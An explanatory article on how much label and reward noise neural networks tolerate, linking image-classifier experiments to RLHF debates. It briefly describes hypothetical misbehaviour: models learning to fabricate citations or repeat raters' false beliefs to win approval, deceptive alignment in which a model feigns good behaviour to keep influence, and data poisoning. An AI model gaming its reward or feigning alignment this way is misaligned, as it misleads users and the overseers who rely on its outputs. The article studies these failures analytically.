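# How much error in a training signal can a network tolerate? Noisy labels, noisy rewards and the exactness of alignment objectives

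## What do noisy labels have to do with alignment objectives?

A neural network learns from a training signal, such as labels attached to examples or scores given to its behaviour. The people and programs that supply these signals make mistakes. Researchers who study label noise, meaning wrong labels in training data, ask how many mistakes a network can tolerate and still learn the right answer. Image classifiers can tolerate surprisingly many. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, face a similar question in a harder setting. Nobody can write down exactly what they want from a general-purpose AI system, so any signal used to train it will be somewhat wrong. Some writers argue from the tolerance of image classifiers that a somewhat wrong signal may be good enough. Others reply that errors in human judgement follow patterns, and that a capable learner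 learns those patterns too.

### Labels, rewards and objectives

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with a label, the answer the network should give. For example, a photograph of a wolf is paired with the word "wolf". The network outputs a probability for each possible label, and training adjusts its weights in small steps to raise the probability of the label in the data. To get a single answer, users commonly take the label with the highest probability, called the top-1 prediction.

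Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, without an answer key. The policy acts or writes something and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. For some tasks, a verifier supplies the reward. A verifier is a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong, for instance by running code against a set of tests.

No such check exists for much of what people want from a chatbot, so developers turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show raters two answers to the same request and record which one each rater prefers. They train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. In the usual formulation, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Finally, they train the policy to earn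 high scores from the reward model, which can score far more answers than any team of raters could read.

Mistakes can enter at each of these points. A rater may record the worse of two answers as the better (a preference flip), the reward model may fit the comparisons badly, or the tests may pass a faulty program. These are all examples of specification error, which is any difference between the training signal in use and the signal that would express what the designers want. Outer alignment is the question of whether a training objective expresses what its designers want. Alignment researchers use the term inner alignment for the separate question of whether the trained model pursues that objective or something that merely coincided with it during training.

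### Kinds of error

Researchers sort label errors by what the wrong label depends on.

The simplest case is uniform error, which depends on neither the example nor its correct label. A database fault that replaced a random fifth of the labels with randomly chosen wrong ones would produce it. With K possible classes and a noise rate δ (the share of labels that are wrong), the right label survives with probability 1 − δ and each of the K − 1 wrong labels appears with probability δ/(K − 1), as Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) set out in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*.

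Errors can also depend on the true class. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of annotators who mislabel wolves as huskies at a fairly constant rate, regardless of the picture's background or angle. A table with one row per true class and one column per recorded label describes this kind of error completely.

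Error that depends on the individual input is even more realistic. A radiologist is more likely to misread a blurry X-ray than a sharp one, even when both show the same disease. Islam and colleagues create such errors deliberately by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. One of their distortions thickens the strokes of a handwritten 4 until its open top closes into a loop, so that it could plausibly be read as a 9.

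The fourth kind of error is deliberate. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) list data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the training labels, as one source of label noise. For example, a spammer might add his own messages to a filter's training data with the label "not spam".

The errors in this list can be random or systematic. Random error can't be predicted from the input beyond a fixed rate, and the database fault is a pure case. Systematic error follows a pattern in the input, so a network can learn it. The misread X-rays are systematic, and so is the spam if the spammer's messages have anything in common. The wolves are a borderline case. Nothing in the photographs shows which wolves the annotators will mislabel, but a network that can recognise a wolf can also learn that it is more likely to be labelled "husky" than "teapot".

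Human error is often systematic. Holmes, Martin and Trueblood (2026) studied annotators who look for rare but important cases such as fraud, manufacturing defects and medical abnormalities. The rarity of these cases biases annotators towards missing them, and systems trained on the resulting labels can learn to miss them too.

More data reduces the effect of random error but may do nothing about bias. *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, a forum post on inferring what people want from what they do, gives an example in which an anchoring bias (the pull of an irrelevant number) shifts the average of a person's choices from $25 to $31.25. If the shift were noise, it would shrink with more observations, but it remains. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell whether the person has ordinary preferences and a bias or odd preferences and no bias, because both explanations fit the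 data equally well. Training a reward model on human comparisons raises much the same problem.

### The argument from digits

Zack Davis made the case for tolerance in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in human extinction. The title alludes to a December 2022 cartoon. As the RLHF Book recounts, the cartoon showed the language model GPT-3 as a monster called a shoggoth, and GPT-3 after RLHF as the same monster holding up a tiny smiling mask.

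Doomimir objects to RLHF because human raters press the thumbs-up button on actions that look good to them, and they are sometimes wrong. Training therefore pushes a model towards working out what earns a thumbs-up and away from what the raters intended. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy, but she does not see how to reconcile it with *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's experiment on handwritten digits, networks did well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Simplicia asks why biased human ratings would not lead to slightly worse performance in a future AI system, "rather than … death."

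A noisy label here is one drawn at random, so it is sometimes correct. If the draws are uniform over ten digits, one reliable label and twenty noisy ones give an average of three labels for the right digit and two for each of the nine wrong ones.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Networks learn the right answer from data in which noisy labels far outnumber reliable ones, provided that the right label remains the most common.
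2. The mistakes of human raters are like that noise. In particular, raters favour the right answer more often than any given wrong one.
3. What holds for a small image classifier and its labels also holds for a frontier AI system and its rewards.
4. A small loss of accuracy does a small amount of damage.
5. So biased human ratings should make a future AI system slightly worse, and no more than that.

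Simplicia gives only the first and last steps, the last as a question, and the other three are needed to connect them. The first step is an experimental result. The second is much shakier. The alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the standard objection to it, that raters' errors are regular and predictable. The digit experiment cannot settle the matter, because Rolnick and colleagues let the noisy label depend on the true class but never on the particular image, and they assumed there were no adversaries. The third step moves from a system that labels whatever it is given to one that produces outputs in order to score well. The fourth is reasonable for sorting digits, but it needs a separate argument for a system that takes consequential actions many times a day.

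In the discussion below the dialogue, John Wentworth took over Doomimir's role and gave some hypothetical cases that bear on the second step. In one, raters share a false belief and reward the model for repeating it. In another, raters like answers with detailed citations but have no time to check them, so the model learns to make citations up. In both cases, raters prefer a wrong answer to the right one on every question of that type, rather than by occasional mistake, so the proviso in the first step fails too.

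Simplicia does not know whether to base her expectations on an extrapolation from a setting that might not apply or on thought experiments whose assumptions might not apply. She adds that both outcomes may be possible for different kinds of systems. Doomimir announces that he has empirical evidence, but the doorbell rings and the dialogue ends before he can present it. One reviewer of the dialogue quotes Davis as saying that Simplicia does not represent anyone in particular.

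Even if her argument from digits succeeded completely, it would leave two other problems unsolved. She brings up a game-playing policy that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level, and that might keep heading for the right-hand edge when the coin is somewhere else. Every reward it received in training was correct, so there was no specification error to tolerate. She also asks Doomimir to set aside deceptive alignment, the hypothesis that a model which understands its situation might feign good behaviour to keep its influence.

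### What a tolerance figure depends on

Whether a network can tolerate errors in its training signal depends on how many there are, what pattern they follow, and how hard training optimises the signal. The claim that "networks can tolerate 80 per cent noise" is therefore incomplete.

How much label noise a network can tolerate depends on both the error rate and the pattern of the errors. With ten classes and uniform errors, the wrong labels are spread over nine classes, so the right label remains the most common until the noise rate reaches 90 per cent. If all the errors for a class land on a single wrong label, as with the wolves and the huskies, the two labels become equally common at 50 per cent. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) derives these same limits, 1 − 1/K for K classes and 1/2, for a family of noise-resistant loss functions (the formulas that measure a network's mistakes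 during training). Noise well below these limits can still harm ordinary training. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025), citing earlier work by Oyen and colleagues, reports that 20 per cent class-dependent noise can cause up to about a 20 per cent drop in test accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether it matters which wrong labels are most common. According to *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), noise that mislabels examples as a similar-looking class is harder than uniform noise because the wrong labels are plausible. But in digit classification, Rolnick and colleagues found that a bias towards easily confused classes did slightly less harm than a bias towards random ones. The difficulty may depend more on how concentrated the errors are than on how plausible they are.

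When errors depend on the individual input, the overall noise rate is no longer informative. Suppose that 2 per cent of the X-rays in a collection are badly blurred and that radiologists misread most of those. The noise rate is below 2 per cent, but most of the blurred X-rays have the wrong label. In a related result, Islam and colleagues found that two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed on degraded images in ways that they did not when a similar amount of noise came from fallible raters.

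Optimisation matters because a policy, unlike a classifier with a fixed test set, generates the answers it is scored on. Training moves it towards the answers that score highest, including any that score highest by mistake. Suppose a reward model scores one answer in a thousand far too high, above every answer it scores correctly. A developer who draws one answer at random will almost never get a mis-scored one. If she draws a hundred answers and keeps the one with the top score, she gets a mis-scored answer about 10 per cent of the time, even though the reward model's error rate hasn't changed. With a thousand draws it is 63 per cent, and with ten thousand it is practically certain.

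### Absorbing and amplifying

To judge whether training tolerates an error, we have to compare how often the signal was wrong with how often the trained system is wrong, measured against the true answers. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines success this way, as a low error rate on clean labels for a learner trained only on corrupted ones.

Training absorbs an error when the trained system makes it much less often than the training signal did, and amplifies it when the system makes it more often. Suppose that annotators label 20 per cent of wolves as huskies, and that a network learns these proportions exactly, giving "wolf" a probability of 80 per cent for every wolf. Its most probable label, or top-1 prediction, is then always "wolf", so taking that label absorbs the error. Drawing labels at random according to the network's probabilities would instead reproduce the annotators'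 20 per cent error rate. If the annotators mislabel 60 per cent of wolves as huskies, the top-1 prediction is "husky" for every wolf, and taking it amplifies the error rate from 60 to 100 per cent.

A policy is judged by the quality that the designers wanted the reward to track. Training has absorbed the reward's errors if the policy ends up about as good as an exact reward would have made it. It has amplified them if a flaw that raters overlooked becomes more common in the policy's answers than in the answers they compared. An extreme form of amplification is overoptimisation, the stage of training when measured reward still rises while true quality falls.

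All of this assumes a measure more accurate than the training signal, and such measures are scarce even for images. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) documents wrong labels in the test sets of standard benchmarks, including a handwritten 9 officially labeled as an 8. The quality of a chatbot's advice has no official label, so experimenters have to use a stand-in, such as a more careful panel of judges or a task whose answers they can check.

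## Why can a network learn the right answer from mostly wrong labels?

Under uniform noise, the right label can still be the most common one even when most labels are wrong, so a network that learns how often each label occurs will rank it first. But noise shrinks the right label's lead over the others, and the smaller the lead, the more data a network needs to detect it.

### The most common label

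Take an image whose true label is k with probability p_k. For a clear photograph of a wolf, the probability of "wolf" is close to 1. A smudged digit might have a probability of 0.7 of being a 4 and 0.3 of being a 9. Now suppose that uniform error corrupts the labels at noise rate δ. The recorded label can end up as k in two ways. Either the true label is k and survives, which has probability p_k(1 − δ), or the true label is something else and an error turns it into k, which has probability (1 − p_k)δ/(K − 1). Adding these gives the share of recorded labels that are k:

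q_k = δ/(K − 1) + p_k × (1 − δK/(K − 1))

The first term is the same for every label, and the second multiplies every p_k by the same number. If that number is positive, the labels keep their order, so the most probable true label is also the most common recorded one. It is positive whenever δ is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90 per cent for ten classes and 50 per cent for two. At the limit all labels are equally common, so the data carry no information about the right answer. Above it the order reverses, so with ten classes and 95 per cent noise, the right label has a share of 5 per cent and each wrong one has 10.6 per cent.

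Rolnick and colleagues instead kept every clean label and added α noisy labels for each one, drawn uniformly from all the classes, including the right one. With ten digits, a clean label and its α noisy labels therefore contain on average 1 + α/10 right labels and α/10 of each wrong label. At twenty noisy labels per clean one, the right label makes up 3/21 of the total and each wrong label 2/21, which is the three-to-two ratio mentioned earlier. At a hundred, the shares are 11/101 and 10/101.

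The experimenters drew the random labels from all ten digits, including the right one. If they had drawn only from the nine wrong digits, with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, the right label would have appeared once in every 21 labels and each wrong one about 2.2 times, and the network should have learned to avoid the right answer. But they report 11 correct labels out of 101 in the noisiest digit experiment, where pure chance would give 10.1, so the draws must have included the right digit. Simplicia's "twenty noisy labels for every correct one" therefore describes a dataset with six wrong labels for every right one.

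Noise of this kind never reaches the limit. With ten classes and α noisy labels per clean one, the noise rate is 0.9 × α/(1 + α). That is 86 per cent when α is 20 and 89 per cent when α is 100, and it stays below 90 per cent however large α becomes. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that learning is robust to "an essentially arbitrary amount of label noise", given enough clean labels. That holds for their way of adding noise, which always leaves the right label a lead of 1/(1 + α) over each wrong one.

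### The price in data

A lead of one percentage point is easy to miss in a small sample. Suppose there are two classes and annotators flip each label with probability e. Among n labels for the same kind of image, the right label leads by n(1 − 2e) on average, but chance typically shifts that lead by up to about √n. For the lead to stand out, n(1 − 2e) has to be several times √n, so n has to grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². Compared with clean labels, this requires about 2.8 times as many examples at a flip rate of 20 per cent, 25 times as many at 40 per cent, 100 times at 45 per cent and 2,500 times at 49 per cent. With a dataset of fixed size, accuracy can therefore fall well before the flip rate reaches 50 per cent.

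In a 2024 paper on ignoring label noise, Zhu and colleagues derived a similar scaling for any method that learns from noisy labels alone. They define the relative signal strength, κ, as the top label's lead over a rival in the noisy labels divided by its lead in the clean ones, using the smallest ratio if there are several rivals. Suppose a picture certainly shows a wolf, and the noisy labels for pictures like it are 60 per cent "wolf", 30 per cent "husky" and 10 per cent "fox". The clean lead over "husky" is 1 and the noisy lead is 0.3, so κ is 0.3. If the most common noisy label is wrong, κ is zero. For two classes with flip rate e, κ is 1 − 2e.

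They proved that, in the worst case, no method can reduce its excess error (the errors it makes beyond those of the best possible classifier) much faster than 1/(κ√n). A learner can nearly match this rate by making as few mistakes as possible on the noisy labels, as if they were clean. To keep the excess error constant as κ falls, n has to grow as 1/κ².

For the diluted digits, κ is 1/(1 + α), so the bound allows the total number of examples needed to grow as (1 + α)². Only one example in 1 + α is guaranteed clean, so the number of clean labels needed would grow as 1 + α. Rolnick and colleagues measured something close to this. Their network needed 2,000 clean digits to reach 90 per cent accuracy with ten noisy labels per clean one, and 10,000 with fifty, a fivefold increase where the formula gives 4.6. The whole training set, including the noisy labels, had to grow from 22,000 examples to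 510,000. Two measurements are a weak test of a formula, but Rolnick and colleagues describe a similar general pattern, in which the number of clean labels needed grows slightly faster than linearly with the ratio of noisy to clean labels. Beyond the critical amount, extra data added little, and networks reached similar accuracy at every noise level.

### Digits, small photographs and ImageNet

Rolnick and colleagues used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). They trained ordinary networks without any method for detecting or correcting bad labels, chose the best of several learning rates for each noise level, and tested on clean labels. The table gives the best network's result at the highest noise level they tried on each collection.

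| Images | Noisy labels per clean one | Share of the right label | Share of each wrong label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy, a more lenient measure, counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five most probable.

More powerful networks tolerated label noise better. With a hundred noisy labels per clean digit, a perceptron (the simplest kind of network, with no hidden layers) reached 40 per cent accuracy. A four-layer convolutional network, a design suited to images, reached 91 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a network with 101 layers lost accuracy more slowly than networks with four or six as the noise increased. At least in these experiments, the more capable networks did not fit the errors at the expense of the right answer.

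Rolnick and colleagues added noisy labels while keeping all the clean ones, which made the task easier for the networks. In most earlier studies, experimenters replaced clean labels with bad ones, so more noise also meant fewer clean labels. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing clean labels does more damage than gaining noisy ones, and that networks always learn better from clean labels than from the same number of noisy ones.

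Each image appeared once with its guaranteed correct label and 20 times with random ones. Tallying these 21 labels would be an unreliable way for the network to find the right digit, because on most images at least one of the nine wrong digits would by chance get as many labels as the right one, or more.

Pooling the labels of many similar images works far better. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. With twenty noisy labels for every clean one, the 4s together get about 18,000 votes for the right label and about 12,000 for each wrong one. That lead is nearly forty times the standard deviation expected from chance. To test whether repeating images mattered, Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 clean digits and attached the noisy labels either to copies of those images or to new ones. The results were essentially the same, so the network must have been pooling evidence across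 images that look alike.

A further experiment supports this. The researchers diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, and accuracy dropped only about half as much as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. When they used images of pure static, accuracy did not drop. Wrong labels seem to do most harm when they are attached to images like those the network will have to classify.

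The noise in all of these experiments was uniform. To test uneven noise, Rolnick and colleagues returned to the digits, with twenty noisy labels per clean one, and made some wrong labels more common than others. In one version they favoured the digits that a network most often confuses with the right one, which they found by repeatedly training on a small part of MNIST and recording the mistakes. In the others they favoured the least confusable digits, or digits in a random order. They gradually increased the unevenness, from uniform noise to the point where the most common wrong label was as common as the right one. In every version, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise for most of that range and collapsed near the end, as the two labels became equally common.

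### How wrong labels cancel

At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's mistakes on each example, and averages the results. Rolnick and colleagues normally used batches of 128. At twenty noisy labels per clean one, a batch has about six labels guaranteed to be correct and 122 random ones. For pictures of a 4, the guaranteed labels all push the network towards 4, while the random labels push it towards all ten digits about equally, so most of their effect cancels out.

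In effect, the network learns from a much smaller batch. Rolnick and colleagues tried batches of 32 to 256 on a small network and found that the larger ones protected better against noise. Training on noisy data also needed a lower learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the rate that worked best on clean labels made training unstable once they added noise.

They also simulated a batch of infinite size, in which the random labels cancel exactly. They did this by replacing the noisy labels with a blended target for each clean image, which gave every class the share of labels it would have had on average. Accuracy did not fall as the simulated noise increased, because perfectly averaged noise weakens the push towards the right answer without changing its direction. So for this kind of noise, any accuracy lost in ordinary training comes from chance variation in finite batches and datasets.

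At twenty noisy labels per clean one, the network that best fits this blended target gives a picture of a 4 about a 14 per cent chance (3/21) of being a 4, and about a 10 per cent chance of being each other digit. Its top-1 prediction is right but has low confidence, and answers drawn at random from its probabilities would be as noisy as the training labels.

### Guarantees and their conditions

The order-preserving argument only helps if networks learn the label frequencies. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) built on earlier proofs that some kinds of neural network are consistent, meaning that their output probabilities approach the true label frequencies as the data grow without limit. A consistent network trained on noisy labels learns the noisy frequencies. If the noise is uniform and below (K − 1)/K, these frequencies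 rank the labels in the same order as the clean ones, so the network's top-1 predictions become as accurate as any classifier's could be.

This greatly improved on an earlier guarantee, for a network with one hidden layer whose training stops early. That guarantee covered noise rates only up to 1/(4(K − 1)), which is less than 3 per cent for ten classes. When Priebe and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, accuracy declined very slowly until the noise rate approached 90 per cent.

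The theorem describes what happens with unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular dataset. It also requires the training method to be consistent. For networks with more parameters than training examples, the existing proofs of consistency require a particular choice of starting weights, step size and number of training steps. The theorem also applies to methods other than neural networks, such as AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, if the user stops training at a suitable point. Without a guarantee of consistency, AdaBoost is highly susceptible to uniform noise.

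Networks tolerate less noise when it is uneven, as with the wolves and huskies. Priebe and colleagues tested this by moving labels only to the next class in the list, so that a mislabelled 3 always became a 4. Their networks tolerated this noise up to the theoretical limit of 50 per cent.

Even below the limit, uneven noise can make the less likely answer the more common label for an ambiguous input. A blurred photograph might have a 55 per cent chance of showing a wolf and a 45 per cent chance of showing a husky. If annotators call 20 per cent of wolves huskies and never make the opposite mistake, they will label such photographs "wolf" 44 per cent of the time and "husky" 56 per cent.

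Zhu and colleagues showed that when every input has one certain answer, the most common label is always right exactly when, for every input, the right label is more common than each wrong one. This holds even if the noise varies from input to input. If inputs may be ambiguous in any way, only uniform noise guarantees that the most common label is right. Where the most common recorded label is wrong, no method that sees only the noisy labels can be relied on to recover the right answer.

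So a network can absorb even a highly regular error if the pictures are clear and the annotators usually get them right.

### What the digit curves show about human raters

Commenters on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* drew opposite conclusions from these experiments. They were debating Yudkowsky's objection that raters' errors are systematic, so a system that learns the ratings faithfully will learn the errors too.

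One commenter took the digit results as evidence against this. The commenter argued that mislabelling a class often, but less than half the time, is a regular error that someone could describe in a sentence. If networks picked up such errors, accuracy should fall noticeably as the errors become more common, but it barely fell in the experiment with uneven noise. The commenter concluded only that the problem isn't an obvious route to disaster, not that labelling mistakes are harmless.

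A critic replied that the experiment, if it is relevant at all, confirms Yudkowsky's story. Rolnick and colleagues never made any wrong label more common than the right one. When a wrong label became as common as the right one, accuracy fell from nearly 90 per cent to about 50, on the critic's reading of the plot. Yudkowsky worries about cases in which raters usually give the wrong answer, and in those cases the network should be expected to learn that answer.

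The critic also explained why the curve is flat for so long. If someone relabels 20 per cent of the 1s as 7s, a well-trained network learns that proportion, just as with the mislabelled wolves, but its top-1 prediction for a 1 is still 1. As the relabelling increases, accuracy should stay nearly flat until the two labels are equally common, when it should drop to about 50 per cent, and then fall to nearly zero. The curve is flat because top-1 accuracy counts only the most probable label, so the flatness doesn't show that the network ignored the errors.

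The first commenter had another answer, that the network's outputs have no meaning apart from the names people give them. If most pictures of a 1 are labelled 7, a network that answers "7" may still have learned to recognise 1s perfectly. This is a fair point when a whole class has the wrong name, since anyone who noticed the mistake could rename the output. It helps less when raters mislabel only part of a class, because the network then gives those inputs the same output as the inputs correctly labelled with that name.

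Another reply used the ImageNet results to challenge the top-1 explanation. If that explanation were complete, accuracy should have stayed flat at every noise level tested, because the correct label was always the most common one. But accuracy fell from the start, even on the lenient top-5 measure. The reply slightly overstated the objection by saying that correct labels were a strict majority throughout, since they stopped being a majority at about one noisy label per clean one. Even at five noisy labels per clean one, though, the correct label was about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one, so the early fall still needs an explanation.

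The top-1 account correctly predicts where accuracy must collapse, but accuracy starts to fall before then, probably because there is too little data for chance variation in the noisy labels to average out. Rolnick and colleagues held the number of clean images fixed, so adding five noisy labels per clean one gave the network six times as many examples in total. By the worst-case bound, it may need up to 36 times as many. The infinite-batch simulation supports this explanation, since accuracy on the digits stopped falling once the noise cancelled exactly. Larger datasets also made up for much of the noise, both on the digits and on ImageNet.

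The critic has the stronger argument about what the digit experiments measured. They include no group of images that the labellers usually got wrong, so they can't show what a network would do with one. The critic, too, thought the experiment was only weakly relevant either way. But the first commenter is right that a regular error does little harm to top-1 predictions while it remains the minority answer. How reassuring this is depends on how often the most common human answer is wrong.

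Zhu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators labelled simple photographs. They used its noisiest set of labels, 40 per cent of which are wrong, and made no correction for the noise. The classifier's inputs were features extracted from each photograph by DINOv2, a vision model that had already learned from unlabelled images. It got 95.7 per cent of the test images right, compared with about 98.7 per cent when trained on the less noisy sets of human labels. A larger network trained from scratch lost much more accuracy as the noise increased.

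They compared classifiers trained on the clean and the noisy labels, and estimated that the most probable human label was wrong for at most about 4 per cent of the photographs. They offer this estimate as a conjecture, and it can only reflect patterns that a linear classifier can learn. If it is about right, most of the annotators' mistakes were of a kind that top-1 prediction can tolerate, even at a noise rate of 40 per cent. For the photographs whose most probable label is wrong, more labels from the same annotators would only make the network more confident in the wrong answer.

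## What happens to the wrong labels that a network memorises?

A large network can pool the labels of similar images, but it can also fit individual training examples, including wrongly labelled ones, without learning a rule that covers them. Researchers call this memorisation. Such a network usually learns the general pattern first and the exceptions later, which is how it can match every wrong label in its training data and still get most new cases right. But the exceptions also affect its answers to new cases. In experiments, image classifiers that fitted every training label repeated the labellers' mistakes on new images at roughly the rate at which they occurred in training.

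### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks on the result. A network with about 1.6 million weights matched all 50,000 random labels. On new images it was right 9.8 per cent of the time, which is about chance for ten classes. A larger network matched 95 per cent of a million random labels on ImageNet. The researchers used the same training settings as for the real labels, and training took at most a few times longer.

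The same small network also fitted all the real labels, and then got 89 per cent of new images right. When the researchers turned off the usual safeguards against overfitting, its accuracy fell only to 86 per cent. These results puzzled statisticians, who had usually explained success on new cases by limits on what a model can fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that if these networks could express only simple patterns, they would have failed to fit the random labels.

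Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on data in which only some of the labels were random. The networks again fitted every label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached the level expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a network learns whatever signal remains and fits the noise by brute force.

### Right answers first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on held-out images during training. This accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest.

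They also trained a network 100 times, each time from a different starting point and for a single pass through the data. With real labels, the network got many images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random data, images differed much less in difficulty. Real data contain easy examples because many images share the same patterns, and a network that has learned such a pattern gets all of them right, whereas each random label has to be learned separately.

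*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) explains why the network learns the shared patterns first. In standard training, each example pushes the network towards its recorded label, and the push is stronger when the network gives that label a lower probability. Suppose there are two classes, and annotators have labelled 100 photographs of wolves, 60 as "wolf" and 40 as "husky".

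1. At the start, the network gives both labels a probability of 50 per cent, so every photograph pushes equally hard. The 60 correct labels outweigh the 40 wrong ones, and the network moves towards "wolf" for all the photographs, including the mislabelled ones.
2. As the probability of "wolf" rises, the correctly labelled photographs push less and the mislabelled ones push more. At 60 per cent, each mislabelled photograph pushes one and a half times as hard as each correctly labelled one, and the two groups balance.
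3. If the network had to treat all wolves alike, it would stop there, with the right top-1 prediction. But every photograph has its own background and angle, and a large network has enough weights to respond to such details. It can therefore go on to fit the 40 wrong labels individually.

Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier goes through the same two stages when it has to separate two clouds of points in nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. Early in training, it gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabelled points. If training continues indefinitely, it memorises every wrong label. They observed the same sequence in a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent label noise. The network first predicted the true label for many of the mislabelled images, then later switched to the wrong one.

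The simplest way to exploit this gap is early stopping, or ending training before the network fits the wrong labels, but the network then also stops learning from the correct ones. Liu and colleagues instead kept a running average of the network's past outputs for each image and added a term to the loss that rewarded agreement with it. This term cancels much of a label's contribution to the gradient when the label contradicts the network's early predictions, and keeps that contribution from vanishing when the label agrees with them. The table compares their method, early-learning regularisation, with standard training on CIFAR-10.

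| Noise | Standard training | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| Uniform, 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| Uniform, 60% | 74.1% | 86.1% |
| Uniform, 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| Class-dependent, 40% | 80.1% | 90.1% |

As in the digit experiments, some of the random labels are correct by chance. A nominal uniform noise rate of 80 per cent therefore makes 72 per cent of the labels wrong, by the conversion in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

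The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a million photographs from shopping websites, labelled using the surrounding text. About 38.5 per cent of the labels are wrong, and early-learning regularisation raised accuracy from 69.1 to 72.9 per cent. The method relies on the network's early predictions being right. If labellers make the same mistake so often that the network learns it early, the running average will include the mistake and the extra term will reinforce it.

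### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

A model overfits when it fits accidents of its training data, such as wrong labels. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar, Simon and colleagues distinguished three kinds of overfitting by what happens to the error on new cases as the amount of noisy training data grows without limit.

- In benign overfitting, the error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve.
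- In tempered overfitting, it settles above that level but below chance.
- In catastrophic overfitting, the model ends up no better than guessing.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers show how the first two differ. The simplest version gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If a random 20 per cent of the training labels are wrong, the copied label is wrong about 20 per cent of the time, however large the training set, which makes this the tempered kind. If the classifier instead takes a vote among several neighbours, and the number of voters grows slowly with the dataset, the wrong labels are outvoted and the error approaches the minimum. A polynomial curve forced exactly through many noisy points is an example of the catastrophic kind, because it swings so wildly between the points that its predictions there are useless.

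Ordinary networks behave like the single nearest neighbour if they train until they fit every label. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 and flipped some of the labels. As the training set grew, the error settled above zero, at a level that rose with the noise. In their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one point of error. This happened even on a trivial task where every true label was the same.

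With early stopping at the best moment, networks trained on photographs of house numbers approached zero error as the data grew, even with a sizeable share of flipped labels, while networks trained to a perfect fit did not. So the same architecture can be close to benign or clearly tempered, depending on when training ends. Mallinar and colleagues used at most moderately sized datasets and left open whether much larger models and datasets behave differently.

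This probably does not contradict the digit experiments, in which networks did well with six wrong labels for every right one. In most of those experiments each image had many conflicting labels, which no network can fit all at once. When Rolnick and colleagues attached the noisy labels to new images instead, memorisation became possible, but accuracy hardly changed, so the networks had presumably not memorised the labels. The guarantee of Priebe and colleagues does not apply to memorising networks either, because training to a perfect fit was not consistent in these experiments.

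### Repeating the labellers' mistakes

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, studied which images such networks get wrong. They labelled the CIFAR-10 images only as animals or objects, so the labels did not identify the cats. They then relabelled 30 per cent of the cats as objects, which made 3 per cent of all the labels wrong. A network that fitted all the labels classified roughly 30 per cent of new cat images as objects, and it did about as well as usual on other animals.

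Another experiment used the ten original classes and relabelled between zero and 100 per cent of one class as another. The trained network's mistakes rose roughly in line with the share relabelled, whereas those of a classifier that always chose the most common label would have jumped at 50 per cent. The flat accuracy curve from the digit experiments therefore depends on the network not memorising, because once a network fits every label, even its top-1 predictions repeat a minority error.

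Nakkiran and Bansal say such a network behaves like a sampler. Its answer for a new cat resembles a random draw from the labels of similar cats, whereas an ideal classifier would give the most common label. They conjecture that this holds for any group of inputs the network could learn to recognise, and they prove it for the nearest-neighbour classifier under mild assumptions. They suspect that networks also rely on something like nearby training examples, but have not proved it.

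When the cat experiment was repeated with a simpler network that couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs, the network's mistakes no longer followed the pattern. A more capable network could therefore reproduce errors more precisely.

The pattern also fails when training stops early and when several networks vote as an ensemble. If each of eleven networks has a 30 per cent chance of classifying a particular cat as an object, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 8 per cent of the time. Voting restores the advantage of the most common label, which each network had lost by memorising.

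### Why sampling matters for language models

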